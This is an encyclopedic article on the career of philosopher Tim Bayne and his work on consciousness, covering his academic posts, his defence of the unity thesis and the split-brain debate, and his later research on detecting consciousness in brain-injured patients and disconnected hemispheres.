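# Tim Bayne's career and work on consciousness

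## Education, university posts and research roles

Tim Bayne is a philosopher of mind and cognitive science, and Professor of Philosophy at Monash University in Melbourne. He is also one of three co-directors of the Brain, Mind & Consciousness program at the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR). Most of his work concerns consciousness. Until about 2015 he mainly studied how it is structured, and since then he has mainly studied how to tell whether a patient, an infant, an animal or a machine is conscious.

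Consciousness here means phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience. A system has it if being that system feels like something. In *What is the Unity of Consciousness?*, Bayne and Chalmers (2003) list what one person might experience at a single moment: the sight of a red book and a green tree, birds singing, faint hunger, a sharp pain in the shoulder, some melancholy, and thoughts about the nature of reality. Having such experiences is different from being awake. Bayne points out in Monash University's *Measuring consciousness* that patients who have come out of a coma may open their eyes and briefly fix on an object. Neurologists have traditionally assumed that many such patients experience nothing.

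In an interview with Amy Wuest, which the Rotman Institute of Philosophy published in June 2016, Bayne said that science informs philosophy more than philosophy informs science. He sees philosophers' useful contributions as separating aspects of consciousness that scientists have conflated and pointing out where a method is weaker than its users think.

| Years | Institution | Degree or post |
|---|---|---|
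| 1994 | University of Otago, New Zealand | BA (Hons), philosophy and religious studies |
| 2002 or 2003 | University of Arizona | PhD, philosophy |
| 2002–2007 | Macquarie University, Sydney | Teaching post in philosophy |
| 2007–2012 | University of Oxford | University Lecturer in the Philosophy of Mind; Fellow of St Catherine's College |
| 2012–2016 | University of Manchester | Professor |
| 2015–2016 | University of Western Ontario | Endowed chair in the philosophy of neuroscience (part-time) |
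| From September 2016 | Monash University, Melbourne | Professor of Philosophy |
| From 2024 | CIFAR | Co-director, Brain, Mind & Consciousness |

The closing years for Oxford, Manchester and Western Ontario are approximate, since they rest on the start of the next post.

### Otago, Arizona and the first posts

Bayne earned a first-class honours degree at Otago in 1994, according to IxTheo's *Bayne, Tim*, a library record that draws on an old Monash staff page. He then went to graduate school in Arizona to work on the philosophy of religion. He told Wuest that he soon realised his fundamental interests were in the philosophy of mind, though he continued to work on the philosophy of religion on the side. He once wrote a paper on the Christian doctrine of the incarnation that borrowed from accounts of split-brain patients, people who have had surgery that largely disconnects the brain's hemispheres.

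In his doctoral thesis, *The unity of consciousness* (2002), Bayne asked what it means to call consciousness unified, whether it has to be unified, and what follows if it does. IxTheo dates the degree to 2003, but the thesis's catalogue entry gives 2002, as does an author note, reprinted by the bookseller TextbookRush, from a book Bayne co-edited. He may have finished the thesis in 2002 and received the degree the following year, but that is a guess.

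The catalogue entry also names a second contributor, David Chalmers, the philosopher known for the "hard problem" of consciousness (why brain processes come with any experience at all). He was probably Bayne's supervisor, since the second name in a thesis record usually belongs to the supervisor, but the entry does not use that word. The two certainly worked together, because they published their joint paper in 2003 with Arizona as the address for both.

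Bayne taught at Macquarie from 2002 to 2007, then moved to St Catherine's College, Oxford, the address given in his 2007 paper *Conscious States and Conscious Creatures*. In that paper he argued that much research on the "neural correlates of consciousness", the brain activity that goes with experience, starts from a mistaken conception of how consciousness is structured. He thought this mistake could lead researchers to look for the wrong explanation. A few years later he won a large grant to develop a better account.

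Bayne was also a postdoctoral fellow at the Australian National University in Canberra and a visiting professor at the École Normale Supérieure and the Institut Jean Nicod in Paris. Closer To Truth's *Tim Bayne* lists both posts without dates, but they predate the June 2016 interview, where they appear among his earlier jobs. In 2015 he was Erskine Professorial Fellow at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, according to CIFAR's *Tim Bayne*.

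### Manchester and "The Architecture of Consciousness"

Manchester hired Bayne as a professor in 2012, according to the university's submission to the REF, the national assessment of research in British universities. Manchester also described him there as a leading figure in the philosophy of mind, though universities tend to write this way in such documents.

His main grant there came from the European Research Council, which funds individual researchers through open competition. The project, "The Architecture of Consciousness", responded to the lack of a widely accepted theory of consciousness after more than two decades of organised research. In the summary on CORDIS, the European Union's database of funded research, Bayne argued that this was partly because nobody had set out clearly enough what such a theory has to explain. He proposed to do that first, by building a model of the general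 features that separate conscious states and creatures from unconscious ones.

The model had five parts:

- Subjectivity: an experience is always an experience for someone.
- Temporality: experience has an organisation in time, so that a listener hears a melody and not just one note after another.
- Unity: a subject's simultaneous experiences belong together as parts of one overall experience.
- Selectivity: some kinds of content can enter consciousness and others cannot.
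- Dimensionality: this is the relationship between what a person is conscious of and the overall condition the person is in, such as dreaming or anaesthesia.

Doctors usually speak of "levels" of consciousness, but Bayne told Wuest that he was not keen on the word because it suggests that the conditions it describes all sit on a single scale. He preferred "global states", which allows for them to differ in several ways at once.

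Most scientists in the field picked one kind of experience, such as seeing motion, and looked for the brain activity underlying it. Bayne did not object to this approach, but he expected faster progress from explaining the features that experiences share. His proposal did not depend on new experiments. He argued that much of the data already existed but was scattered across philosophy, psychology, psychiatry and neuroscience, and that few people had tried to put it together. The grant of about €1.48 million therefore supported a small philosophical team and its meetings. According to the Architecture of Consciousness Project, Bayne directed the work with two postdoctoral researchers, Tom McClelland and Jonathan Farrell, and the group held workshops on the project's themes.

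The project was scheduled to run from March 2013 to February 2018, but it closed in 2016, the year Bayne left for Australia.

### Western Ontario

In December 2014 the philosophy news blog Leiter Reports announced that Bayne would take a part-time endowed chair in the philosophy of neuroscience at Western Ontario the following summer (*Two new lateral appointments at Western Ontario*, 2014). According to the blog post, he would stay at Manchester until at least 2018 to direct the European project. The project's grant was originally due to end that year, but Bayne moved to Monash before then.

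One attraction of Western for Bayne was Adrian Owen, a neuroscientist who uses brain scans to look for consciousness in patients who cannot respond. Bayne told Western News in January 2016 that his interest had lately moved from the structure of consciousness to how to measure it. He said that many universities have eminent neuroscientists but that a lot of them do not see the point of philosophy, whereas Owen and his colleague Mel Goodale valued talking to philosophers.

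Bayne held the chair briefly. During that time he joined the Rotman Institute, Western's centre for philosophy of science, and organised its 2016 conference with Jacqueline Sullivan and Michael Anderson. The conference was about how psychology should classify mental states and abilities, and was the fourth event he had helped run on that topic. When he left, he expected to return regularly, and he continued to collaborate with Owen.

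### Monash and "Measuring the Mind"

Bayne arrived at Monash University in September 2016 with a Future Fellowship, an Australian Research Council award for mid-career researchers. The fellowship funded the project "Measuring the Mind: A Framework for Building a Consciousness Meter", which Monash dates from 12 September 2016 to 31 March 2021. Monash names Bayne as the only investigator.

The fellowship funded work on a problem about evidence for consciousness. Everyone agrees that ordinary waking adults are conscious, but people disagree about newborns and fetuses, and about which animals are conscious. They also disagree about what would count as evidence either way, so more data alone may not settle anything. Bayne outlined two ideas to Wuest. One was to treat consciousness as a natural kind, a category whose members share an underlying nature, as samples of gold do. If it is one, researchers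 might identify the shared nature through the clear cases and then look for it in the unclear ones. The other was to study how scientists in other fields have built trustworthy measures.

Whether consciousness is a natural kind is open to question, and Bayne suggested in 2016 that it is only as an idea to explore. He has kept the idea, and his later proposals for testing animals and AI systems for consciousness depend on it.

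Monash suited the project because its philosophers and neuroscientists already had ties. Doctoral students in neuroscience can have philosophers on their committees, and philosophy students can have neuroscientists on theirs. Bayne has called connections of that quality very rare. Several of his philosophy colleagues work on related subjects: Jennifer Windt on dreaming, Monima Chadha on the self, and Jakob Hohwy on the principles behind mental processing. Hohwy led a second project, "The integration of perception and thought", from May 2019 to December 2022, with Bayne and R. Moran as the other chief investigators. In 2021 Bayne shared the arts faculty's Dean's Research Award with seven others, including Hohwy, Windt and Chadha. He also belongs to the Monash Centre for Consciousness and Contemplative Studies, according to The Transmitter's *Tim Bayne*.

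CIFAR lists Bayne as a consulting editor of the journal *Mind and Language* since 2017 and as a member of the advisory board of Oxford's Loebel Lectures and Research Programme since 2014.

### The CIFAR program

CIFAR's members keep their own university jobs, and the institute supports their work on a shared question for years at a time. Its Brain, Mind & Consciousness program grew out of an international call for proposals that drew researchers from eight countries. Owen and Goodale, both at Western, led the winning proposal in June 2014. According to Western News' *Goodale, Owen to lead human consciousness network* (2014), they wanted to find the biological basis of human consciousness that sets people apart from other species. They wanted the group to include neuroscientists, philosophers, ethicists and clinicians.

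Most members of CIFAR's *Brain, Mind & Consciousness* program are now neuroscientists and psychologists. Its three co-directors are Bayne, Liad Mudrik of Tel Aviv University and Anil Seth of the University of Sussex. The twelve other fellows include Owen, Marcello Massimini in Milan, Lucia Melloni in Bochum, Steve Fleming in London and Axel Cleeremans in Brussels. Goodale chairs the advisory committee, whose other members are Stanislas Dehaene, Eva Jablonka and Rafael Malach. Early-career researchers join for about two years as Global Scholars. One of them, Megan Peters, has since become a fellow, and another, Adeel Razi, works at Monash.

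Early in 2020, Anil Seth, a fellow since 2016, replaced Goodale as co-director of CIFAR's Azrieli program in Brain, Mind & Consciousness, while Owen stayed on as the other co-director. The University of Sussex announced the appointment on 20 January in *Neuroscientist named co-director with leading consciousness research program* (2020), and CIFAR announced it on 26 March in *Anil Seth named co-director of Azrieli program in Brain, Mind & Consciousness* (Rutka, 2020).

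In the second step, CIFAR appointed Bayne and Mudrik, until then fellows of the program, as co-directors in 2024. The exact date is not public, but it was most likely in the second half of the year. *How does the brain give rise to the mind?* (Irving, 2024) still described Owen as one of two co-directors in June, and *Shaping the Future* (Khan, 2024) had reported the new appointments by 12 December. Owen became a fellow again and Seth stayed on, so the program then had three co-directors.

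Bayne was organising joint work before that. In May 2024 he and twelve others published "Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond", and all thirteen have held places in the program. CIFAR presumably means this paper when it describes, in its 2024–2025 impact report, a "global study" to redefine how researchers detect consciousness. That description is a little overstated, since the paper is a review article.

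The program also has a $1,091,815 training grant from the Templeton World Charity Foundation for 2022 to 2027, mainly for five winter schools on the scientific study of consciousness.

In March 2026 CIFAR's board renewed the program after outside experts reviewed it. The founders had asked what makes human consciousness special, but the program's aims have widened a good deal since 2014. Do (2026), in *CIFAR announces research program decisions for 2025-2026*, describes research on consciousness in humans, nonhuman animals and "synthetic biological systems", and lists developing clinical and computational markers for detecting it among the program's goals. Its researchers now have to work out where else consciousness might occur, which is close to the question Bayne brought to Monash ten years earlier.

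## Books and the unity of consciousness

Bayne's doctoral thesis, the 2003 paper with Chalmers, and his best-known book, *The Unity of Consciousness* (2010), are all about how one person's experiences fit together. He has also written or edited books on delusion, thought, religion and the mind in general.

### What it is for experiences to be unified

People mean several things when they call consciousness unified, and Bayne and Chalmers began by separating them. In objectual unity, a person experiences several features as belonging to one object, such as the colour and shape of a red book. This depends on how things seem, so even the experience of a hallucinated book would have it. Spatial unity is looser. A person who sees a car to the left of a tree experiences two different objects in one space.

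Neither kind of unity covers everything a person experiences at once. A pain and a bird's song have no object in common, and melancholy does not seem to have a location. All these experiences belong to the same person, but that is true by definition, so we learn nothing about consciousness from it.

Bayne and Chalmers therefore looked for a kind of unity that could hold among all of a person's experiences without being trivial. They distinguished access unity from phenomenal unity. Two experiences have access unity if the person can use their contents jointly in speech, reasoning and action. They have phenomenal unity if there is something it is like to have both together. Someone reading with a sore shoulder sees the page, feels the pain, and also has a larger experience of seeing the page while feeling the pain, which contains the other two.

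The technical word for this containment is "subsumption". Roughly, experience A subsumes experience B if having A and B together feels the same as having A. Subsumption is plausibly transitive, so whatever contains the page-and-pain experience also contains the pain. If one experience contains everything else a person is experiencing at a given moment, it is that person's total conscious state.

The claim that everyone has a total conscious state needs an argument. Anyone who sees a page and feels a pain is in the combined state of doing both, but it does not follow that the combined state is itself an experience. The philosopher Susan Hurley took seriously the possibility that two experiences could each be unified with a third but not with each other, in which case no single experience would contain all three.

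Bayne and Chalmers also considered defining subsumption by logical entailment, where experience A entails experience B if nobody could have A without B. But some experiences may depend on others had at the same time. If a certain kind of shoulder pain could occur only alongside a headache, having the shoulder pain would entail having the headache, but the shoulder pain would not subsume the headache.

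Bayne and Chalmers argued that access unity can fail. Their main example was an experiment by the psychologist George Sperling (1960), who briefly showed people three rows of four letters, then played a tone indicating which row to report. People got about 3.3 of the four letters right, whichever row it was. When he asked for the whole grid, they reported only about 4.5 of the twelve letters. Each row seems to have been available for report, but not all three together. Bayne and Chalmers thought it somewhat more plausible that people experienced the whole grid in detail and could report only part of it. The experiment has other interpretations, but their argument needed only the possibility that access unity breaks down while phenomenal unity survives.

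### The unity thesis

In the 2010 book, Bayne argues that a conscious subject necessarily has, at any given time, a single total conscious state that subsumes every conscious state the subject has at that time.

For most of the book, a "subject" is a human animal. Mendelovici (2011) pointed out in *Review of Tim Bayne's The Unity of Consciousness* that this makes the thesis harder to defend. If a patient seemed to have two separate sets of experiences, Bayne could not reply that two subjects, each perfectly unified, were sharing one body. Bayne uses "necessarily" to mean only that there are no kinds of case in which a human being's consciousness is divided. He allows that new surgery might divide it or that other species might lack unity.

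Bayne's positive evidence comes from introspection. When people consider their experience as a whole, they judge it to be unified. He then works through the apparent counterexamples, which include schizophrenia, dissociative identity disorder (once known as multiple personality disorder), unawareness of one's own disabilities, hypnosis, and the hardest case, the split brain.

### Split-brain patients

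Surgeons began cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the brain's hemispheres, in the late 1930s to stop epileptic seizures from spreading. Patients could still drive and hold down jobs, and early researchers could find nothing wrong with their thinking.

Later experiments did find unusual behavior in split-brain patients, and Bayne describes a typical experiment in *The Unity of Consciousness and the Split-Brain Syndrome* (2008). A researcher shows a patient the word "key-ring" so that "key" falls in the left half of her visual field and "ring" in the right half. Each word goes to the opposite hemisphere, and the left hemisphere usually controls speech. The patient says she saw only "ring", but with her left hand she may pick out a picture of a key and ignore pictures of a ring and a key-ring.

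On the usual reading, a split-brain patient shown "key" to one hemisphere and "ring" to the other has a separate stream of consciousness in each. Bayne took the argument for this seriously. If a single experience contained both words, she should experience "key" and "ring" together, and nothing she says or does suggests that she does.

In 2003 Bayne and Chalmers had suggested that a split-brain patient might experience both words but be unable to use them jointly, somewhat like Sperling's viewers. By 2008 Bayne had found two problems with this. Sperling's viewers said they had seen more letters than they could name, but split-brain patients don't report anything similar. A limit on how much information patients can use at once also doesn't explain why the left hand can pick out a key but not a ring, since the two tasks are equally hard.

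Bayne still rejected the two-streams reading, because split-brain patients integrate more than it predicts. Most can compare the relative motion and size of things across the two halves of the visual field, even when they cannot compare colour or shape. They also behave like one person in daily life. A defender can explain this by saying that both hemispheres usually take in the same scene and so have duplicate experiences. Bayne replied that the hemispheres' thoughts and intentions would presumably still differ, and that this should show in behaviour.

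The philosopher Michael Lockwood had proposed a middle position, partial unity, which has the structure Hurley discussed. For example, the patient's experiences of the words "key" and "ring" might each be unified with the patient's mood but not with each other. Bayne conceded that this fits the experiments better than two streams of consciousness do, but objected that it may not be coherent, because it is hard to conceive of there being anything it is like to be such a patient.

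Bayne drew his own proposal, the switch model, from the neuropsychologist Jerre Levy. Levy and colleagues showed patients pictures made by joining half of one face or object to half of another. The patients nearly always gave a single response, and the other hemisphere showed no sign of disagreement, even through facial expression. Patients tended to respond to the half in the left visual field when matching pictures by appearance, and to the half in the right when matching them by function.

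According to the switch model, a patient has one stream of consciousness that moves between the hemispheres as her attention shifts. Both hemispheres keep processing information, but they take turns supporting consciousness. In the key-ring experiment, she is conscious of "key" at one moment and "ring" at another, and the switch is fast enough that she seems conscious of both at once. The model also fits a study in which six patients could report letters or digits that appeared in either half of the visual field alone, but often missed one side when both halves contained something.

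A person would presumably notice if her experience kept jumping like this. Bayne admitted that he had no full answer, but he compared split-brain patients with people who neglect the left side of space after brain damage. Researchers asked some of these people to imagine standing in Milan's Piazza del Duomo with their backs to the cathedral and describe the square, and they left out the buildings on their left. When they imagined the square from the opposite end, they named those buildings and left out the ones they had just described. The inconsistency did not seem to trouble them. This makes it plausible that a split-brain patient could miss the switches, but it is not evidence that the switches happen.

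### The critics and the 2013 symposium

In a 2011 review of Bayne's book, the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker said its conclusion was too strong. Bayne had claimed only that the switch model was a serious rival to the other two, yet he wrote that "the unity thesis is secure". Shoemaker argued that if the evidence rules out none of the three models, it shows at most that the thesis may well be true. Masrour argued similarly in *Unity, Mereology and Connectivity* that showing the data are compatible with unity gives readers little positive reason to believe in it.

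The case for the thesis therefore relies heavily on introspection, and Mendelovici raised what is probably the strongest objection to that reliance. Introspection may be good at detecting unity among the experiences it reaches, but if a person had two streams of consciousness, a judgement made in one might not reach the other, just as nobody can introspect a neighbour's experiences. A divided person could therefore sincerely report being unified. Mendelovici allowed that introspection may still support the thesis enough to make it worth defending against counterexamples.

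Bayne's case against duplicate experiences has a related problem. He identifies an experience by what it is like, when it occurs and whose it is, so one person cannot have two identical experiences at the same time. As Mendelovici noted, this would let Bayne dismiss almost any supposed case of two streams in advance, and a thesis meant to be open to evidence should not have such an easy defence.

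*Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* held a symposium on the book in 2013, with commentaries by Robert Van Gulick and Jesse Prinz. In his *Précis of The Unity of Consciousness* (2013), Bayne said there was good "(although far from decisive)" reason to think that consciousness is necessarily unified, at least in human beings. This is much more cautious than "secure", but still stronger than what Shoemaker thought Bayne had justified, and it does not answer Mendelovici's objection about introspection. In *Replies to commentators* (2014), Bayne responded to Masrour, Van Gulick and Chris Hill, and discussed the sense in which unity is necessary, among other topics.

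Critics also disagreed with him about what a subject is. At the end of the book Bayne drops the assumption that subjects are human animals. He imagines Cerberus, a two-headed dog with a separate stream of consciousness in each head, and concludes that one animal could house two selves. He proposes instead that a self is a "virtual" object. The experiences in a stream represent themselves as belonging to someone, and the self is whoever they represent. On this view selves are unified by definition. Shoemaker wondered why, in that case, Bayne had spent so much of the book defending the unity of human animals. The best answer is probably that defining the self doesn't settle the medical question of whether one human brain ever supports two streams at once.

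### What later split-brain studies add

In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues reported that a split-brain patient, D.D.C., could respond accurately, with either hand or in words, to things in either half of his visual field. On the classic account, he should have been unable to say anything about the left half. They concluded that he was still a single agent with a unified consciousness.

Bayne, Pinto and ten others then reviewed the field in *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020). They reported that every patient tested so far could detect and locate things anywhere in the visual field. When earlier patients said they had seen nothing on the left, they may have meant that they could not identify what was there. But most patients still cannot compare the shapes or identities of objects across the midline. So perception seems largely divided, while control of action seems largely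 unified. Two agents might be coordinating, or one agent might be receiving information that does not fit together, as when a film's sound is out of step with the picture. The reviewers agreed that the evidence could not settle how many conscious subjects there are. The new results do not support only the switch model, since a single stream that took in both sides at once would also explain them.

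*Visual integration across fixation* describes another experiment with D.D.C. that bears on introspection. He was asked to match pairs of stimuli. When the two were on opposite sides of the midline, he performed at chance but was more confident than when they were on the same side. One possible explanation is that the surgery damaged his insight into his own abilities, which is the kind of blindness Bayne's switch model requires. The researchers thought it more likely that his automatic visual processing was split while his conscious processing remained unified. On either explanation, his sense that he could compare the two sides was wrong, which supports Mendelovici's worry.

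Bayne's own view has also shifted. He wrote *Consciousness after split-brain surgery* (Schechter and Bayne 2021), a paper on D.D.C., with Elizabeth Schechter, whose book *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains* defends the view that some human beings have more than one conscious mind. They argued that a person who acts as a single agent need not have fully unified experience, and that it is uncertain whether D.D.C. is unified in either sense. They added that split-brain consciousness "may be partially unified", which is Lockwood's position. Bayne had doubted that this position was even coherent, and if it is correct, the unity thesis is false.

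Some of the disagreement may be due to anatomical differences between patients. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* concerns a patient, BT, whose surgeon left a small part of the back of the corpus callosum intact. On tasks that normally reveal a split, BT did about as well as people who have had no surgery. A patient who seems unified is therefore weak evidence about split brains unless scans confirm that the cut was complete.

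### Cognitive phenomenology

The unity thesis applies to all of a person's conscious states, so its scope depends on which states are experiences. Bayne and Chalmers put thoughts about the nature of reality on their list, but said only that there is "arguably" something it is like to think about philosophy. *Cognitive Phenomenology* (2011), which Bayne edited with the philosopher Michelle Montague, is about whether thinking has an experiential character of its own, apart from the images, inner speech and feelings that everyone agrees can accompany it.

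Galen Strawson, one of the contributors, gives a well-known argument in favour. Jacques and Jack listen to the same news broadcast in French, but only Jacques knows the language. Both men hear the same sounds, yet their experiences seem to differ, and the obvious difference between them is that Jacques understands. So understanding seems to add something to what his experience is like.

Sceptics such as Prinz accept that the two men's experiences differ but explain the difference without cognitive phenomenology. Jacques hears separate words where Jack hears a blur, and the news may also call up images for Jacques or make him anxious. Apart from these effects, it is unclear that any difference remains. This is a serious problem for Strawson's argument, which works only if the two men's sensations and emotions are the same, and in practice they rarely would be. But the sceptics have not shown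 that these effects explain the whole difference.

Bayne leans towards the more generous view of what counts as an experience. In his 2008 paper, he counted conscious thoughts among his experiences, and one of his examples of phenomenal unity was tasting coffee while having a word on the tip of one's tongue.

### The other books

Bayne edited two books published in 2009. *Delusion and Self-Deception*, with the philosopher Jordi Fernández, examines how far emotions and desires explain irrational beliefs. In the Capgras delusion, for example, a patient believes that an impostor has replaced a close relative. One explanation is that the patient recognises the face but no longer has the usual emotional response to it. In ordinary self-deception, by contrast, people believe something partly because they want it to be true. The book also covers how much delusion and self-deception have in common.

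The other was *The Oxford Companion to Consciousness*, a reference work with short entries by many contributors. Bayne's co-editors were Patrick Wilken and Axel Cleeremans, who had also edited the volume containing the 2003 paper. The book aims to cover what philosophers, psychologists and neuroscientists need to know about each other's work on consciousness.

He wrote the next three books alone, for students and general readers. *Thought: A Very Short Introduction* (2013) discusses what thoughts are, how a brain could produce them, whether animals and infants think, and whether people are responsible for what they think. In *Philosophy of Religion: A Very Short Introduction* (2018), he returned to the subject he had gone to Arizona to study. It covers the concept of God, the arguments for God's existence, the problem of evil, and whether faith needs good arguments.

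*Philosophy of Mind: An Introduction*, a textbook published around the start of 2022, appears to be his latest book. Its central question is how minds fit into a physical world, and it draws on the sciences of the mind as well as philosophy.

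## From describing consciousness to detecting it

Bayne's work on unity assumed that the people being studied were conscious. The split-brain debate was about whether patients had one stream of consciousness or two, not whether they were conscious. Patients who show no response at all raise the more basic question of whether they are conscious, and by 2016 this had become Bayne's main interest. He told Western News that philosophers had written a lot about how consciousness relates to the brain, but much less about when it is appropriate to say that a creature has it. He said Adrian Owen's research on brain-injured patients forces people to face that question.

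### The patient who imagined tennis

In 2006 Owen, then at Cambridge, and his colleagues scanned a 23-year-old woman who had suffered a severe brain injury five months earlier. Her doctors had diagnosed a vegetative state. Patients in this state are awake at times but show no sign of awareness. Doctors usually look for awareness by asking the patient to do something, such as squeeze a hand.

Owen's team gave her instructions that she could follow without moving. On some trials they asked her to imagine playing tennis, and on others to imagine walking through her home. According to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, they asked her to do this for 30 seconds and then relax, and repeated the sequence several times. A functional MRI scanner tracked changes in blood flow, which indicate where the brain is active.

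During the tennis trials, activity rose in the supplementary motor area, which helps plan movements. During the house trials, it rose in the parahippocampal gyrus, the posterior parietal lobe and the lateral premotor cortex. According to *The Potential Role of fNIRS in Evaluating Levels of Consciousness*, healthy people doing the same tasks showed activity indistinguishable from hers. Owen's team concluded that she understood the instructions, chose to follow them, and was therefore aware.

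Her response lasted until the researchers told her to relax. If the word "tennis" had simply triggered an automatic response, without any understanding, it would probably have faded quickly.

In a follow-up study of 23 patients with her diagnosis, four could also produce the right brain activity on request. Researchers later detected covert command following with EEG, which records electrical activity through the scalp and is much easier to use at a bedside. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* (2024) reports that they have also found it in intensive care, soon after the injury. One estimate, in *The Clinical Utility of fMRI for Identifying Covert Awareness* (2014), is that up to 20% of patients who seem entirely vegetative after careful testing may be aware.

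Bayne has called this line of research a central impetus for his own project on measuring consciousness. In 2016 he argued that a scan shows brain activity, from which consciousness has to be inferred. Deciding which kinds of activity are good evidence of consciousness requires theoretical assumptions. In the tennis study, the main one is that nobody can repeatedly follow an instruction for half a minute at a time without being conscious. This is plausible, since healthy people who do such things can say that they were conscious at the time. But it is still an assumption when applied to a badly damaged brain, and it can't be tested with the scanner.

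A lack of response is much weaker evidence of unconsciousness than a response is of consciousness. A patient who shows no response may be conscious but deaf, unable to understand speech, or unable to concentrate for 30 seconds.

### Are there levels of consciousness?

Owen's patient also did not fit well into the usual medical categories. Neurologists tend to rank patients by level of consciousness, with coma at the bottom, then the vegetative state, then the minimally conscious state, in which a patient shows slight or intermittent signs of awareness. Bayne, Owen and Jakob Hohwy argued against the idea behind this ranking in their 2016 paper "Are There Levels of Consciousness?".

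Hohwy said in Monash University's *Changing our understanding of consciousness* that people are always either conscious or not, and that what varies is how much they are conscious of and what they do with it. He was rejecting the claim that consciousness comes in degrees, which was part of the view he and his colleagues opposed. On that view, a person's global state is simply a matter of how conscious that person is. Hohwy thought it would be more useful to ask whether a patient hears the voices of relatives at the bedside or only unintelligible noise.

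Bayne argues that the second part fails even if consciousness has degrees, because two people can be in different global states without one being more conscious than the other. Someone in a vivid dream may have rich visual experience but very little control over what they think or do, while someone under mild sedation may have duller experiences but still be able to answer questions. There seems to be no good reason to rank either as more conscious.

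In an interview, *How to study consciousness as a natural phenomenon* (Bayne, Bucci and Koroma 2019), Bayne discussed a paper he had written with Olivia Carter against the idea, held by some researchers, that the psychedelic state is a "higher" state of consciousness. If it were higher in the sense in which the vegetative state is lower, psychedelic drugs should improve all kinds of thinking, but they seem to strengthen mental imagery and impair decision-making.

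So global states need more than one dimension, but Bayne admitted in the interview with Bucci and Koroma that the 2016 paper gave no clear guidelines for choosing them. He suspected that a good choice would have to take into account both what a person in a given state can do and what kinds of content the state allows them to experience. He was unsure whether the lack of guidelines was a flaw, but it surely is one for doctors, who can't place a patient on dimensions that haven't been specified.

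The three tried to bring the argument into medicine. In 2017 they called for a complete overhaul of the categories for disorders of consciousness. The next year, Bayne and his co-authors responded to a proposal by the neurologist Lionel Naccache to rename the minimally conscious state. They objected that Naccache still had only two main categories, and that patients would benefit from a finer classification (Bayne 2018). Bayne hoped that better categories would help doctors predict who will recover and, eventually, choose treatments.

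In *Degrees of Consciousness*, Lee (2023) defends the idea that consciousness comes in degrees, arguing that the best-known objections to it fail. He thinks that whether it does depends on which theory of consciousness is correct, but that most of the theories imply that it does. Lee and Mankowitz make a related argument in *The Gradability of 'Conscious'*, that it makes linguistic sense to ask whether one creature is "more conscious" than another.

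Having several dimensions doesn't by itself rule out comparisons either. Health has many dimensions, but someone with a cold is still healthier than someone with pneumonia. Bayne's argument is therefore strong against putting every global state on one scale, but weaker against the claim that some states are more conscious than others. Lee could be right that consciousness comes in degrees even if the medical ranking is wrong.

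### Islands of awareness

Owen's patient could not respond outwardly, but she could hear. In *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (2020), Bayne, Seth and Massimini considered brain tissue with neither input nor output. They define an island of awareness as a stream of consciousness that is not shaped by the body or the outside world and cannot affect what a body does.

They approached the idea through less extreme cases. People who go blind can keep visual imagery and dreams. People with locked-in syndrome may be able to move only their eyes and are plainly conscious. Severe Guillain–Barré syndrome, a disease of the nerves outside the brain, can block much of a patient's sensation and cause paralysis so complete that the condition resembles brain death. Some of these patients later recall being vividly conscious. A true island would never reconnect, so no one could later report the experience.

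One candidate is a brain outside a body. Vrselja and colleagues took pig brains up to four hours after death, supplied them with oxygen and nutrients in a solution, and restored some cell functions for several hours. They saw no brain-wide electrical activity, but the solution contained a drug that suppresses it. Bayne and colleagues asked what to conclude if a team repeated the experiment without the drug and saw organised activity.

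The candidate that researchers can study is a brain hemisphere disconnected by an operation called hemispherotomy. In some children with severe epilepsy, surgeons cut the connections between a damaged hemisphere and the rest of the brain but leave the hemisphere in the skull with its blood supply. The child is conscious, thanks to the other hemisphere. The question is whether the disconnected hemisphere is conscious too.

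There was already some reason to doubt that isolated cortex (the brain's outer layer) could be conscious. In animal experiments, isolated pieces about 30 by 20 millimetres across settle into slow waves, roughly one per second, much like those of dreamless sleep. The likely cause is the loss of input from deeper structures such as the thalamus. Bayne and colleagues pointed out that these structures might only activate the cortex, in which case electrical stimulation might replace them. But if the structures are themselves part of what produces consciousness, no amount of stimulation would make isolated cortex conscious.

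In *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (2025), Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, including Bayne, Seth and Massimini, examined ten children who had had this kind of surgery. Surgeons had disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of the children and a large part of one in the other three. The researchers compared EEG recordings from up to a year before surgery with recordings from between about six months and three years after it. The children were awake for each recording, and the researchers used only stretches without epileptic activity.

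The main measure was the spectral exponent, β, which describes how steeply EEG power falls as frequency rises. Power follows roughly P(f) ∝ f^β, where β is negative, so on logarithmic axes it forms a straight line with slope β. Doubling the frequency halves the power if β is −1 and quarters it if β is −2. A more negative exponent means slow activity dominates, as it does in deep sleep and under anaesthesia.

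After surgery, the exponent became more negative in the disconnected cortex of all ten children but did not change significantly on the other side. The researchers compared these results with recordings from 44 healthy children, awake and asleep. The connected side matched wakefulness, while the isolated cortex fell between the second and third (deepest) stages of non-dreaming sleep. Nine of the ten values for isolated cortex lay outside the range for healthy children who were awake.

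Colombo and colleagues concluded that the isolated cortex probably has reduced awareness or none, but called the support for this provisional. People woken from the deepest stage of sleep sometimes report an experience, though about 70% of the time they report none. Unlike normally sleeping cortex, the isolated cortex lacked sleep spindles, the short bursts of faster activity that depend on the thalamus, and its slow waves were smaller and longer than those of normal sleep. Electrodes on the scalp could have missed small areas that were behaving differently. The cortex was also diseased, and its activity was somewhat slow even before surgery.

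The evidence from brain scans is more mixed. Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, studied a network of brain regions that are active together when people daydream or remember. They scanned 26 people after hemispherotomy, but only eight had isolated hemispheres intact enough to analyse. In those eight, activity in the network's regions still rose and fell together as it does in healthy people, although the normal opposition between this network and other regions was weaker. Bauer's team think consciousness requires this network, but they don't claim the network is sufficient for it. The network can persist in deep sleep, anaesthesia and coma, so their result is compatible with the EEG findings. For now, the evidence leans against awareness in the isolated hemisphere.

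Both teams suggest the perturbational complexity index as the next step. To calculate it, researchers stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse and measure how complex the electrical response is. A conscious brain usually gives a more complex response than an unconscious one.

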